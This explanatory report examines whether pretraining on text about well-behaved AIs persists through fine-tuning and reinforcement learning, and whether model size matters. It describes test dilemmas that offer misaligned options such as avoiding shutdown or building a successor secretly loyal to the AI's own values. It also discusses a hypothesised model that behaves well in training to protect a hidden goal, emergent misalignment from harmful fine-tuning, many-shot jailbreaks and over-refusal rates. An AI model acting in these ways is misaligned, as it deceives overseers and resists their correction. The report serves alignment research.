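# Scale and dose gaps between pretraining-persistence experiments and frontier reinforcement learning

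## Training stages and what it means for an effect to persist

Developers train large language models in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from trillions of words of general text. Some researchers have studied whether this text affects how the finished model behaves. They make a pretraining intervention by adding documents to the text, such as stories about AI systems that behave well, or by removing documents from it. Then they put the model through the later stages of training and check whether it still behaves differently from a model that never had the intervention. If it does, the effect persists.

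Most of these experiments use models with a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and fairly brief later training. Frontier models, the strongest that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build, are far larger and go through long reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and tasks that involve tools. It is far from clear that the experiments' results carry over to frontier models.

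### How a language model is made

During pretraining, the network receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns a probability p to the token that comes next, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the average of −log p over the text. This stage trains the network only to predict text. The resulting base model can continue a recipe or a villain's monologue equally well and has no consistent manner of its own.

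Few developers publish all their training stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did so in *Olmo 3* for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The pretraining mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the next stage used a further 50 or 100 billion tokens rich in long documents.

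Midtraining has no standard definition, as Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They use the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training that is longer than fine-tuning and shorter than pretraining, usually on more specialised data with some general text mixed in. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the stage by the changes developers make to the quality of the data, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the length of text the model can take in at once. The boundary between midtraining and post-training is not sharp. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into their midtraining mix, so their base models had already trained on assistant-like text before post-training began.

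Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example conversations. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only the tokens in the assistant's replies count towards the loss. Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use this second model. Instead, it trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the probabilities the model gave them at the start of the stage.

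In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts each problem several times, and a program checks its answers. A common recipe then gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right and a right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Agentic reinforcement learning applies the same principle to multi-step tasks, in which the model edits files, runs programs or searches the web, and the reward often comes only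 at the end. The steps the model takes affect its reward only if they change the result or the developer scores them separately.

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, base training took about 47 days and the first round of post-training about nine, on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Ettinger and colleagues report that the team then continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors, which improved the model.

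### Where the assistant's character comes from

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, offers an account of why early text could still matter after post-training. To predict text well, a base model has to be able to imitate the people and characters who appear in it, and the paper calls these imitated characters personas. On this account, post-training selects one persona, the Assistant, and refines it. The model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, so it draws on what it has read about how AIs behave. If that reading included many well-behaved AIs, the Assistant should start out better.

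There is some evidence for this. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and others trained a model on descriptions of an assistant called Pangolin that answers in German. When prompted to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example had shown this behavior. Marks and colleagues also cite Lu and others, who found a direction in the internal activity of several models that corresponds to being an assistant, and found the same direction in those models before post-training. Marks and colleagues caution that this second kind of evidence may be skewed, because internal features that persist from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates, in which case researchers will find a disproportionate number of the persisting ones.

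In the formal version of the persona selection model, pretraining gives the language model a probability distribution over possible Assistants. Each post-training example is then evidence that raises the probability of personas that would have produced that reply and lowers the probability of those that would not.

If fine-tuning worked by multiplying the odds of a safe Assistant by the same factor in every model, an early difference between models would never vanish, but it would get harder to notice. In a toy example with only two possible Assistants, one that acts safely and one that does not, the odds of the safe one are 1 to 1 in an ordinary base model and 4 to 1 in a base model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Post-training then supplies evidence that multiplies the odds by 11 in both models, which raises them to 11 to 1 and 44 to 1, or about 92% and 98%. The gap between the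 models shrinks from 30 percentage points to 6, but the odds in the second model are still four times those in the first, and would remain so after any amount of further shared evidence.

Real fine-tuning need not follow the rules of probability, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of their model, in which fine-tuning is simply conditioning on evidence, somewhat too strong for the data. They also expect that a massive increase in post-training would give AI models more opportunity to acquire goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no persona. Their impression, which is not a measurement, is that their model predicted AI behaviour no worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. However, they think it plausible that their model will become much less useful.

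### The experiment and the retention ratio

The basic experiment compares a treated model, which received the pretraining intervention, with a control model, which did not. Everything else should match, including the amount of training. In Liu and colleagues' study of how midtraining affects skills, for instance, the control model continued training on general web text for the same number of tokens. Both models then go through the same later training, and the researchers test them before and after it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a typical study of conduct, used models with 6.9 billion parameters, applied SFT and DPO as the later training, and tested the models with two-option questions.

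When two models go through "the same later training", they learn from identical text under SFT and DPO, but under RLVR they share only the problems and the settings. Each model learns from its own attempts, and two models that start out different will write different attempts. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes taking a treated and a control version of a one-billion-parameter model through SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR under the same settings. It studies the traces that training data leave in a model rather than the model's behavior, but the same design would work for both.

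Write T₀ and C₀ for the scores of the treated and the control model before the later training, and T₁ and C₁ for their scores after it. The retention ratio is

R = (T₁ − C₁) / (T₀ − C₀).

Suppose a model's score is the percentage of test scenarios in which it takes the safe action. Before post-training, the treated model scores 80 and the control scores 50. Afterwards, they score 70 and 58. The difference has shrunk from 30 points to 12, so R = 12/30 = 0.4. An R of 1 means the whole difference remains, and an R of 0 means none of it does. R can exceed 1 if the difference grows, and it is negative if the control ends up scoring higher than the treated model. R is imprecise when the initial difference is small. For example, if the difference is 4 points before post-training, with an uncertainty of 3 points either way, and 2 points afterwards, R could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.

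Education research uses a similar ratio, because the effects of educational programmes also tend to shrink once the programmes end. *Timing Matters* cites a meta-analysis that put the "conditional persistence rate" of such effects at 45% after six to twelve months and 18% after one to two years.

### Three ways for a difference to close

A low R means that the two models have become more alike on the test, but we can't tell from R how that happened. The invented results below all have the same starting point and end with a difference of 6 points.

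| What happened | Treated model | Control model | Difference | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 80 → 56 | 50 → 50 | 30 → 6 | 0.2 |
| Catching up | 80 → 80 | 50 → 74 | 30 → 6 | 0.2 |
| Saturation | 80 → 98 | 50 → 92 | 30 → 6 | 0.2 |

Under erosion, the treated model loses most of the intervention's effect. Under catching up, it loses nothing, but later training teaches the control much the same behavior in a different way. Under saturation, both models score so close to the maximum that the test can barely distinguish them. The toy calculation above is an example of saturation. The gap in scores shrank, but the ratio of failure rates grew. Before post-training the control failed two and a half times as often as the treated model (50% against 20%), and afterwards it failed four times as often (8% against 2%). A harder test might show a wide gap again.

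Only erosion, then, means that later training destroyed something. A little algebra separates the two sources of the change:

(T₀ − C₀) − (T₁ − C₁) = (T₀ − T₁) + (C₁ − C₀).

The left side is how much the difference shrank, which is 24 points in every row. The first term on the right is the treated model's loss and the second is the control's gain. They are 24 and 0 for erosion, 0 and 24 for catching up, and −18 and 42 for saturation. Real results will often be mixtures of these cases. R doesn't separate the two terms, so a study that reports R should also report all four scores. Even those scores can't show whether a treated model that stays at 80 kept its early tendency or lost it and learned the same conduct again from post-training.

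Erosion may not be the only concern. When an effect fades, some people in education call it "catch-up", since the children who had the programme have forgotten nothing. Education Next's *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?* rejects this as misleading. In a randomised trial, the control group represents what would have happened to the treated children without the programme, so if the controls have caught up, the treated children are where they would have been anyway.

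In schools, control groups do usually seem to catch up. *On the mechanisms of intervention effect fade-out* (Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 studies of programmes for pupils at risk of falling behind. It reports evidence against forgetting, and most support for explanations in which the treated pupils keep improving but more slowly than the controls. Measurement problems accounted for a small part of the fading. *The Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements* (Hulme, West and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports results from two years after a 20-week language programme. Among the children who could be followed up, the average score on the main language test rose from 47.4 to 57.0 in the treated group and from 43.7 to 55.9 in the control group, though the test items had changed slightly in between. The raw difference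 fell from 3.7 points to 1.1, a retention ratio of about 0.3. A modest benefit remained after the researchers matched the children on starting scores and other characteristics.

The same disagreement applies to language models, although their differences may not close in the same way as children's. A developer deciding whether a pretraining intervention is worth its cost should care about the final difference between the treated and control models, T₁ − C₁, on a test where neither scores near the maximum. To that developer, the control model catching up is as disappointing as the treated model getting worse. But someone who claims that heavy reinforcement learning wears away a model's early character has to show that the treated model itself got worse.

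### Persistence, robustness and generalisation

Resistance to jailbreaks is one of three properties that are easy to confuse with persistence. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it not to do. It doesn't change the model's parameters, whereas persistence concerns what happens when training changes them. A tendency could survive months of further training and still give way to a clever prompt. The persona selection model suggests that a prompt containing many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests could have this effect, because the examples are overwhelming evidence, within that conversation, that this Assistant complies with everything.

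Hostile fine-tuning changes a model's parameters with the aim of removing its good conduct, while ordinary post-training has other aims and does any damage as a side effect. An effect's survival under one kind of training is therefore weak evidence that it would survive the other. Training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can also make a model behave badly in general, even if nobody intends harm. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that the effect of their intervention lasted through SFT and DPO, but the intervention did not mitigate emergent misalignment.

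Finally, generalisation concerns whether an effect extends to new situations, not whether it survives later training, so a researcher can test it before post-training begins. In the same study, documents about well-behaved AIs improved the base model's answers even on questions the documents did not cover, while documents about misbehaving AIs worsened answers only on the questions they covered. An effect can therefore persist on familiar questions without extending to unfamiliar ones. Most readers of these experiments want both persistence and generalisation, because they care about dispositions, which are stable tendencies across situations, including untested ones.

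Three gaps separate the typical experiment from a frontier model, and Tice and colleagues list all of them among the limitations of their own work. Their models are orders of magnitude smaller than the largest in commercial use. Their later training was comparatively short and included no RLVR and no training aimed at reasoning. They also use a crude measure, a choice between two written options in a single exchange, to stand in for what a model would do over a long task with tools and real consequences. These gaps need separate treatment because they may not all affect persistence in the same direction. A larger model might retain an early disposition more firmly, while longer reinforcement learning might weaken it, and a poor measure could hide either effect.

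## Experiments on small models with light post-training

Two research groups have pretrained language models from scratch, with and without text meant to shape the assistant's character, and then checked how much of the difference remained after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues added documents about AI systems to the pretraining text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) added short comments in the assistant's voice.

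Minder and colleagues describe earlier attempts to do some alignment during pretraining. Korbak and others (2023) conditioned pretraining on human preferences. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and others (2025) filtered web text, rewrote unsafe documents as safer narratives, added refusals and moral education, and tagged harmful passages to steer what the model writes.

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

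Tice and colleagues pretrained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained them on another 50 billion. The control model trained on this text unchanged. The main treated model also trained on synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes situation and acts well. These documents resemble research papers, news articles, textbook chapters or film summaries, and they describe what the AI did and why it rejected the alternatives. Another model trained on a similar amount of text about AIs that misbehave. For the fourth model, the team removed most writing about AI, using a list of terms that flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents, and replaced it with other documents from the same corpus.

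Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from essays, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned action always brings some advantage, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. The team generated roughly 2,800 documents about good conduct for each of the 2,671 questions from essays and podcasts, and none for the 1,503 questions from the textbook.

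Before post-training, the control chose the misaligned action in 45% of the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. On the textbook questions, the control did so in 40% and the treated model in 6%, so the treated model had not just memorised answers. Removing text about AI from the training data helped less, lowering the rate to 31% on the questions with matching documents and 22% on the textbook questions.

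The textbook questions still resemble the documents, since both concern AIs in the sort of dilemma that AI safety researchers write about. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the characters a steadfast AI companion, but it worked much less well. They suggest that the primary reason may be how closely their main documents match the test. Another possible reason is that most of a story is plot and scenery. In either case, the 9% figure is for text that directly addresses the kind of question in the test, and we shouldn't expect positive fiction about AIs to have the same effect.

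### What remained after fine-tuning

All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens, followed by a round of DPO that took five hours on six processors. Tice and colleagues tested the resulting models under several system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation). Under the HHH prompt, which tells the model it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, the control chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the treated model.

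These figures can't go straight into the retention ratio, because the base models never received the HHH prompt, and the prompt itself improves the answers. Under a plainer prompt, which says only that the model is an AI assistant, the control's rate is 41%. The plain prompt is close in wording to the one the base models received, though not identical, so it allows a fairer comparison. Using rates of misaligned choices, with the control's rate first so that the differences are positive,

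R = (41.0 − 12.4) / (44.7 − 9.2) = 28.6 / 35.5 ≈ 0.81.

On the textbook questions the same calculation gives 0.87. So most of the difference survived.

Of the remaining 7 points, 3.2 come from the treated model getting worse, from 9.2% to 12.4%, and 3.7 come from the control getting better. The treated model's worsening is small, and part of it may be due to the change of format, since a base model completes a text and a fine-tuned model answers in a chat.

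The appendix has enough figures to do the same for the other models. The table below covers the questions with matching documents, and R compares each model with the control.

| Change to the base model's text | Misaligned choices before post-training | Misaligned choices after | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 44.7% | 41.0% | – |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 0.70 |
| Good conduct, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 0.81 |
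| Good conduct, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 0.54 |
| Good conduct, short final stage | 0.9% | 14.4% | 0.61 |
| Bad conduct, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | −2.3 |
| Bad conduct, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 0.26 |
| Bad conduct, short final stage | 73.5% | 47.5% | 0.23 |

The strangest result came from the model trained throughout on text about misbehaving AIs. It started 6 points worse than the control and ended 14 points better, so its R is negative. The exact value of R means little because the starting difference was so small, but the reversal is too large to attribute to the wording of the prompts. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. They report that this model's misalignment rate fell sharply early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on text about bad conduct, and that they found no obvious mistake in their set-up that would account for the drop.

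A model may have to know what misconduct looks like before post-training can steer it away from misconduct, and Tice and colleagues cite findings of this kind about toxic text. But this doesn't fully explain why documents about bad conduct helped only when they came early. The models that read them in midtraining or just afterwards remained 6 or 7 points worse than the control. The team trained only one model per condition, so the reversal could be a quirk of a single run.

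Late documents about bad conduct also lost far more of their effect than late documents about good conduct, with an R of about 0.25 against 0.54 and 0.61. This may be because the fine-tuning conversations mostly contain decent replies, which agree with the documents about good conduct and contradict those about bad conduct. If so, the 0.81 comes from favourable conditions, and a good disposition might lose more of its effect, as the bad ones did here, if later training rewarded bad conduct.

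Whether the effects persisted also depended on the test. The documents about good conduct had lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a personality questionnaire, but post-training removed most of the differences between models on such traits.

Some outside models' scores give another reason for caution. With the plain prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action 13.6% of the time, and its predecessor Olmo 2 did so 13.0% of the time. Neither had the intervention, yet both scored close to the treated model's 12.4%. Tice and colleagues copied their fine-tuning and DPO largely from Olmo 3, but their own control remained at 41%. Something else in the Olmo models' training must explain their better answers, possibly their stronger base models, which do much better on mathematics and other benchmarks. GPT-5.2 scored below 1% with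 the HHH prompt. On this test, an untreated model with better training can score about as well as a treated one, and a frontier model's rate is so low that any improvement would be hard to measure.

Tice and colleagues argue that the early text could still be useful in that case. A model might pick up an unwanted goal at the start of post-training, recognise that it is in training, and behave well to protect the goal. A model whose values are already close to the intended ones when post-training begins may be less likely to do this. The researchers did not test this idea, and their models are too weak to scheme in this way.

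### Early and late insertion

Tice and colleagues recommend late insertion as efficient because it lets a developer work on an existing base model. The model trained on the documents in a short final stage, after midtraining, received about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the model trained on them throughout, and it did only 2 points worse. Late insertion therefore looks like a good choice for a developer who will do no more post-training than Tice and colleagues did.

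But the late models lost more during post-training. The one with the short final stage went from 0.9% misaligned choices to 14.4%, and the midtraining one from 6.0% to 20.2%. In both cases the treated model's own decline accounts for more than three quarters of the lost difference, and the control's improvement accounts for the rest. The same pattern appears in a second set of models, which Tice and colleagues trained on text without the usual discussion of AI. Measured against that set's control, R is 0.78 for documents throughout, 0.49 for midtraining only and 0.60 for the short final stage. This agreement makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of one run.

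The models that started training on the documents early also trained on about ten times as many of them, so it is unclear whether the earlier start or the larger number of documents made the effect last. Minder and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effects of timing and quantity.

Their method starts from a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and dangerous capabilities. A language model reads the first part of a web document and writes a first-person comment, about 53 tokens long, that cites relevant articles by number. Minder and colleagues call these comments reflections and inserted them into about 10% of the pretraining documents. A classifier had flagged roughly half of the annotated text as harmful, and the rest was ordinary. A special marker precedes each reflection and later opens the assistant's turns in conversation. The model being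 trained cannot attend to the reflection when it predicts the rest of the document.

The main models have 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, about 0.55% of which are reflections. One model (the "early" model below) was trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining, and another (the "late" model) was trained on the same reflections only in midtraining. A third was trained on them in both stages, and two controls were never trained on them. All five then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 short conversations, without DPO or reinforcement learning.

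Minder and colleagues tested the models' grasp of the constitution with 678 questions, each with four options that all sound defensible. In one, a town wants more households to sign up for composting, and the options include enrolling everyone automatically, shaming those who haven't joined, and publishing the real figures. The early model chose the option that fits the constitution 66.7% of the time, and the ordinary control 55.2%. Reflections in midtraining alone had very little effect. On a separate set of moral dilemmas that the constitution doesn't target, the early model chose the risky action about 18 points less often than the control and 19 points less often than the late model. This gap was much smaller in a 1.7-billion-parameter version. But the control did best on corrigibility, which in these dilemmas means not resisting human changes to the AI's behaviour or goals.

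Resistance to jailbreaks followed a different pattern. All the models with reflections resisted better than the controls, and the late model did at least as well as the early one.

So the same text had a stronger effect on values when it came early, at least in this experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the late model's final stage had almost three times as many update steps as the stage it replaced, since the team could fit only one annotated document into each training sequence. It is also unclear how this result fits with those of Tice and colleagues, where late documents came close to matching early ones in the final scores. Their documents described conduct in situations very like those in the test, whereas each reflection was about the web page it was inserted into. Late text may be enough to teach specific conduct but not a broader set of values.

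### Persona binding

In the experiment with reflections, the difference between models grew during post-training. Before fine-tuning, the early model scored 52.1% on the constitution questions and the control scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their scores on the dilemmas differed by 2.8 points. After fine-tuning, the differences were 11.5 points on the constitution questions and 18.2 points on the dilemmas. A retention ratio would not be useful here because the starting differences are too small and the prompts changed too much between the two measurements.

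Minder and colleagues attribute the growth to what they call persona binding. On their account, pretraining on the reflections gives the model another persona it can imitate, one with the constitution's values, and fine-tuning then has to attach the assistant to that persona. If fine-tuning fails to do this, the values stay in the model but don't show in the assistant's behavior.

To test this, they fine-tuned the models on two sets of conversations with the same user prompts. In the matched set, the model that had written the reflections also wrote the assistant's replies, following the constitution and citing its articles. The ordinary set kept the original replies from public datasets. The early model's advantage on the dilemmas appeared only after fine-tuning on the matched set. Using the same marker for the assistant in both stages made little difference, so the content and style of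 the replies seem to link the assistant's behavior to the earlier reflections.

A more mundane explanation is possible. The matched replies themselves teach the constitution, and a model already trained on 51 million comments by the same writer in the same style may learn more from 300,000 further examples. Pretraining would then have prepared the model for this particular fine-tuning, without necessarily creating a persona for the assistant to adopt.

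Minder and colleagues also picked five articles of the constitution and, for each one, removed every fine-tuning example that cited it. They then gave the fine-tuned model prompts that would normally call for the article. The control never cited a missing article, since nothing in its training had mentioned it. The early model still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate on average, and it cited four of the five. Something it learned only in pretraining therefore affected the assistant's replies, which the less interesting explanation would not predict. But the other 79% depended on fine-tuning examples about the article, and a model can cite an article without acting on it.

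The share of safety examples in the matched set mattered little for values. The early model kept its lead on the constitution questions and the dilemmas as Minder and colleagues raised that share from zero to 60%. The increase mainly improved resistance to jailbreaks, and most of that gain came from the first 5%.

The *Safety Pretraining* models show that fine-tuning can change behavior considerably when the pretraining stays the same. With its original instruction tuning, the released model refused 33.2% of harmless requests that sound sensitive. When Minder and colleagues instead applied their own fine-tuning to the same base model, it refused 17.3%, but more jailbreaks succeeded.

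If binding works as Minder and colleagues think, a retention ratio near zero could have two causes. Later training might have destroyed the disposition, or it might have attached the assistant to another persona and left the first one intact but unused. The usual before-and-after test can't distinguish between them. A researcher could try a small amount of matched fine-tuning at the end to see whether the treated model recovers the conduct faster than the control.

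When fine-tuning conflicts with the earlier text, a small amount can be enough to override it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which used models of up to 110 billion parameters, found that 164 conflicting examples among 8,192 could overturn a motive that 190 million tokens of midtraining documents had taught.

### Further training on other subjects

Both groups continued training their finished models on material unrelated to values. This is closer to industry practice, where developers keep adding skills after safety training.

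Tice and colleagues trained the models further on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training. Earlier research by Ji and others had suggested that further training might make models revert towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, but these models showed no sign of that. This suggests that the late models' decline during post-training was not the start of a continuing one, which makes it less alarming. However, the extra training used less than a fifth as many tokens as the original fine-tuning, and the models had already seen some of the multiple-choice material in midtraining.

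Minder and colleagues then trained the models with reflections on 60,000 examples from ChemPile, a collection of chemistry texts, and every model scored lower on both the constitution questions and the dilemmas. The models trained with reflections from the start kept their lead. The share of plain harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early reflections gave no clear protection.

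A difference between treated and control models can persist while both become less safe. If each loses 10 points, R is 1, but a developer would be unlikely to consider the outcome a success.

The chemistry training also left the models less able to answer a question with a single letter, which may explain part of the decline. On a sample of items, the total probability placed on the four answer letters fell from 60% to 13.5% for the early model and from 86% to 12% for the control. Minder and colleagues reworded the constitution questions to compensate, which recovered much of the early model's score. Without that correction, a researcher could easily have mistaken a change in how the model answers for a change in its values.

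Minder and colleagues repeated the chemistry training with only 3,000 safety examples from the original fine-tuning mixed in, equal to 5% of the chemistry examples. This method, called replay, is a standard way to stop a network from forgetting old skills while it learns new ones. It brought the success rate of harmful requests back to about 2% for every model and reversed most of the decline on values. Replay repaired the controls too, so the result is little evidence of how durable pretraining's effects are. But it suggests that developers may avoid much of the damage by continuing some safety training alongside other training.

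The values also persisted better than the refusals when Minder and colleagues edited the models' weights directly. They found the direction in the models' activations associated with refusing a request and removed it. All the models then became easy to jailbreak, and those with reflections lost the most resistance. But the early models still had the best scores on the constitution questions and the dilemmas.

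The documents about good conduct did not protect models against emergent misalignment, which is a harder test than training on chemistry or Python because those subjects give a model no particular reason to behave badly. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their models on three sets of subtly harmful replies: wrong medical advice, reckless financial advice, and encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. They trained only small add-on matrices, not the full network. GPT-4o then graded the models' answers to open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. It counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. All four models became broadly misaligned on all three sets, and one that had been trained on text about good AIs throughout pretraining recommended absolute censorship. No version of the pretraining text gave consistently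 better results than the others.

The same documents had kept most of their effect through 4 billion tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. In these experiments, the content of later training mattered more than its quantity. The effect of reinforcement learning is therefore hard to predict from its size alone, since a long run on honest mathematics problems and a shorter run that rewards cheating might affect a model's character very differently.

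### Training that neither group tried

Neither experiment included reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues say it is an open problem whether persona binding survives reinforcement learning, and point out that some developers already spend about as much computation on it as on pretraining. Both groups also leave open the effect of deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Tice and colleagues note that the safety examples in their post-training did not target the risks in their test. Training that did might have brought the control much closer to the treated model.

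A complete run of one model took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 processor-hours and cost roughly $35,000, and they could not afford to repeat runs with different random seeds. Minder and colleagues also report results from a single seed. The published error ranges therefore cover variation between prompts or questions, but not variation between training runs of the same model.

Later training used very few tokens compared with pretraining. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 0.7% as many tokens as were used in pretraining, and Minder and colleagues used about 0.03% as many.

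## Whether model size strengthens or weakens the effect

The two groups that pretrained models from scratch trained models of up to 3 and 6.9 billion parameters, while *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion. Early text might affect a model that large more or less than it affects a small one. It is hard to tell which, partly because big models differ from small ones in several ways at once.

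### What changes when a model gets bigger

Parameters and pretraining tokens tend to grow together, but not in fixed proportion. A common estimate of the most efficient ratio is 20 tokens per parameter. Minder and colleagues used about 59 for their smaller model and 167 for their larger one, and Tice and colleagues used 72. Developers often use much higher ratios. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama-3-8B, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The amount of intervention text can grow with the corpus or stay fixed. A larger model trained on more text can also do things that a small model can't.

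Persistence grows with scale only if several conditions hold. A larger model must learn at least as much from the intervention as a small one. It must also lose less of what it learned per unit of later training, by enough to outweigh the extra later training that frontier models receive. What survives must also govern behavior that only large models are capable of. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about compassion, predicts substantially larger effects in frontier models, all else being equal. That may be right, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

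### The same intervention at two sizes

Minder and colleagues ran their experiment on 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, and again on 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. At the smaller size, the early model, which was trained on the reflections from the start, chose the risky action in moral dilemmas about 4 points less often than the late model. At the larger size, the gap was 19 points. On the hardest third of the constitution questions, the early model's advantage grew from about 7 points to 14. On the full set of constitution questions and on jailbreaks, the gap barely changed between the two sizes.

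Minder and colleagues conclude that small experiments may underestimate what early text can do. Another possibility is that the small models were too weak to follow the dilemmas, so their choices couldn't show their values. All five chose the risky action between 63% and 67% of the time, whatever their training. If weakness is the explanation, the advantage of early text might stop growing once models understand the questions. But the small models did differ on the full set of constitution questions, where the early model scored 37% and the control scored 26%, about what guessing would give.

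Model size may not have caused the growth in the effect. The larger models had 1.8 times as many parameters, but they also trained on five times as many tokens and 51 million reflections instead of 10 million, and had a somewhat different architecture. The fine-tuning set stayed the same, so for the larger models it was a fifth as large relative to pretraining. Each condition had one training run, so chance could also account for some of the growth.

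The larger model showed a larger difference after the same fine-tuning, and most of that difference appeared only during fine-tuning. This is evidence that the larger model gained more from the reflections, but the comparison doesn't measure whether their effect would last longer.

Two data points are also weak evidence about frontier scale. If the advantage on the dilemmas kept rising at the same rate with each doubling of parameters, it would reach about 170 percentage points at a trillion parameters, which is impossible. The growth has to level off or reverse at some model size, but the data don't show which.

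Baines and colleagues found that midtraining had no effect on the behaviour of a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose they tried, up to 50 million tokens, but did affect models with 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters. In one test, they midtrained models on a fictional charter for assigning trading crews, then fine-tuned them on examples of five of its seven rules. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two rules from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter model, and from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model. Larger models therefore seem to learn more from such documents and to apply them more widely.

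A few conflicting examples overrode what models of different sizes had learned in midtraining. In a second test, which used an invented version of Python, fine-tuning left out some of the language's rules, and models of every size followed those rules less often as fine-tuning went on.

### Elasticity

The idea that large models retain their pretrained behavior despite later training comes mainly from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They call a model elastic if a small amount of training can undo its alignment. Formally, suppose training on a dataset A turns a pretrained model M into an aligned model M′. M is elastic if some simple procedure, using a dataset B much smaller than A, turns M′ into a model within a small fixed distance of M. They measure distance by how well a model compresses text, which is equivalent to how well it predicts text.

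The theory predicts that further training changes a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs in series, where the same force stretches a loose spring more than a stiff one. For a model pretrained on 500 billion tokens and fine-tuned on 4 billion, further training would change the fit to the fine-tuning data 125 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

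Placing material in pretraining may not protect it from later training. The documents about well-behaved AIs came to only about 5.5 billion tokens. If we treat them as a separate dataset, they are barely larger than the fine-tuning set and should be almost as easy to disturb. The theory assumes separate datasets with independent distributions, and it doesn't establish whether documents that make up 1% of the corpus are as hard to change as the rest.

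Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. One, resistance, is that a model moves back towards its pretrained state more easily than away from it. They saved Llama models at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training backwards, from later to earlier, gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though in some the losses differed by less than 0.001. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so this is fairly weak evidence for resistance.

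The other prediction, called rebound, is that models with more alignment training fall back faster. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more examples in the first round started higher and fell faster, then levelled off. The initial fall was also steeper in Qwen models with 4 and 7 billion parameters than in one with 0.5 billion. Among TinyLlama versions pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, it was steeper in those with more pretraining.

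A simpler explanation for the effect of size is that larger models tend to learn faster from any examples. The second round of training rewarded exactly the behaviour that Ji and colleagues counted as a decline, so a steep fall could mean that the model reverted to its pretrained behaviour or just that it learned the new behaviour quickly. Training on neutral material would better separate these explanations, and Tice and colleagues saw no reversion when they continued training on unrelated subjects. Ji and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how elasticity depends on the number of parameters.

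### Forgetting in larger models

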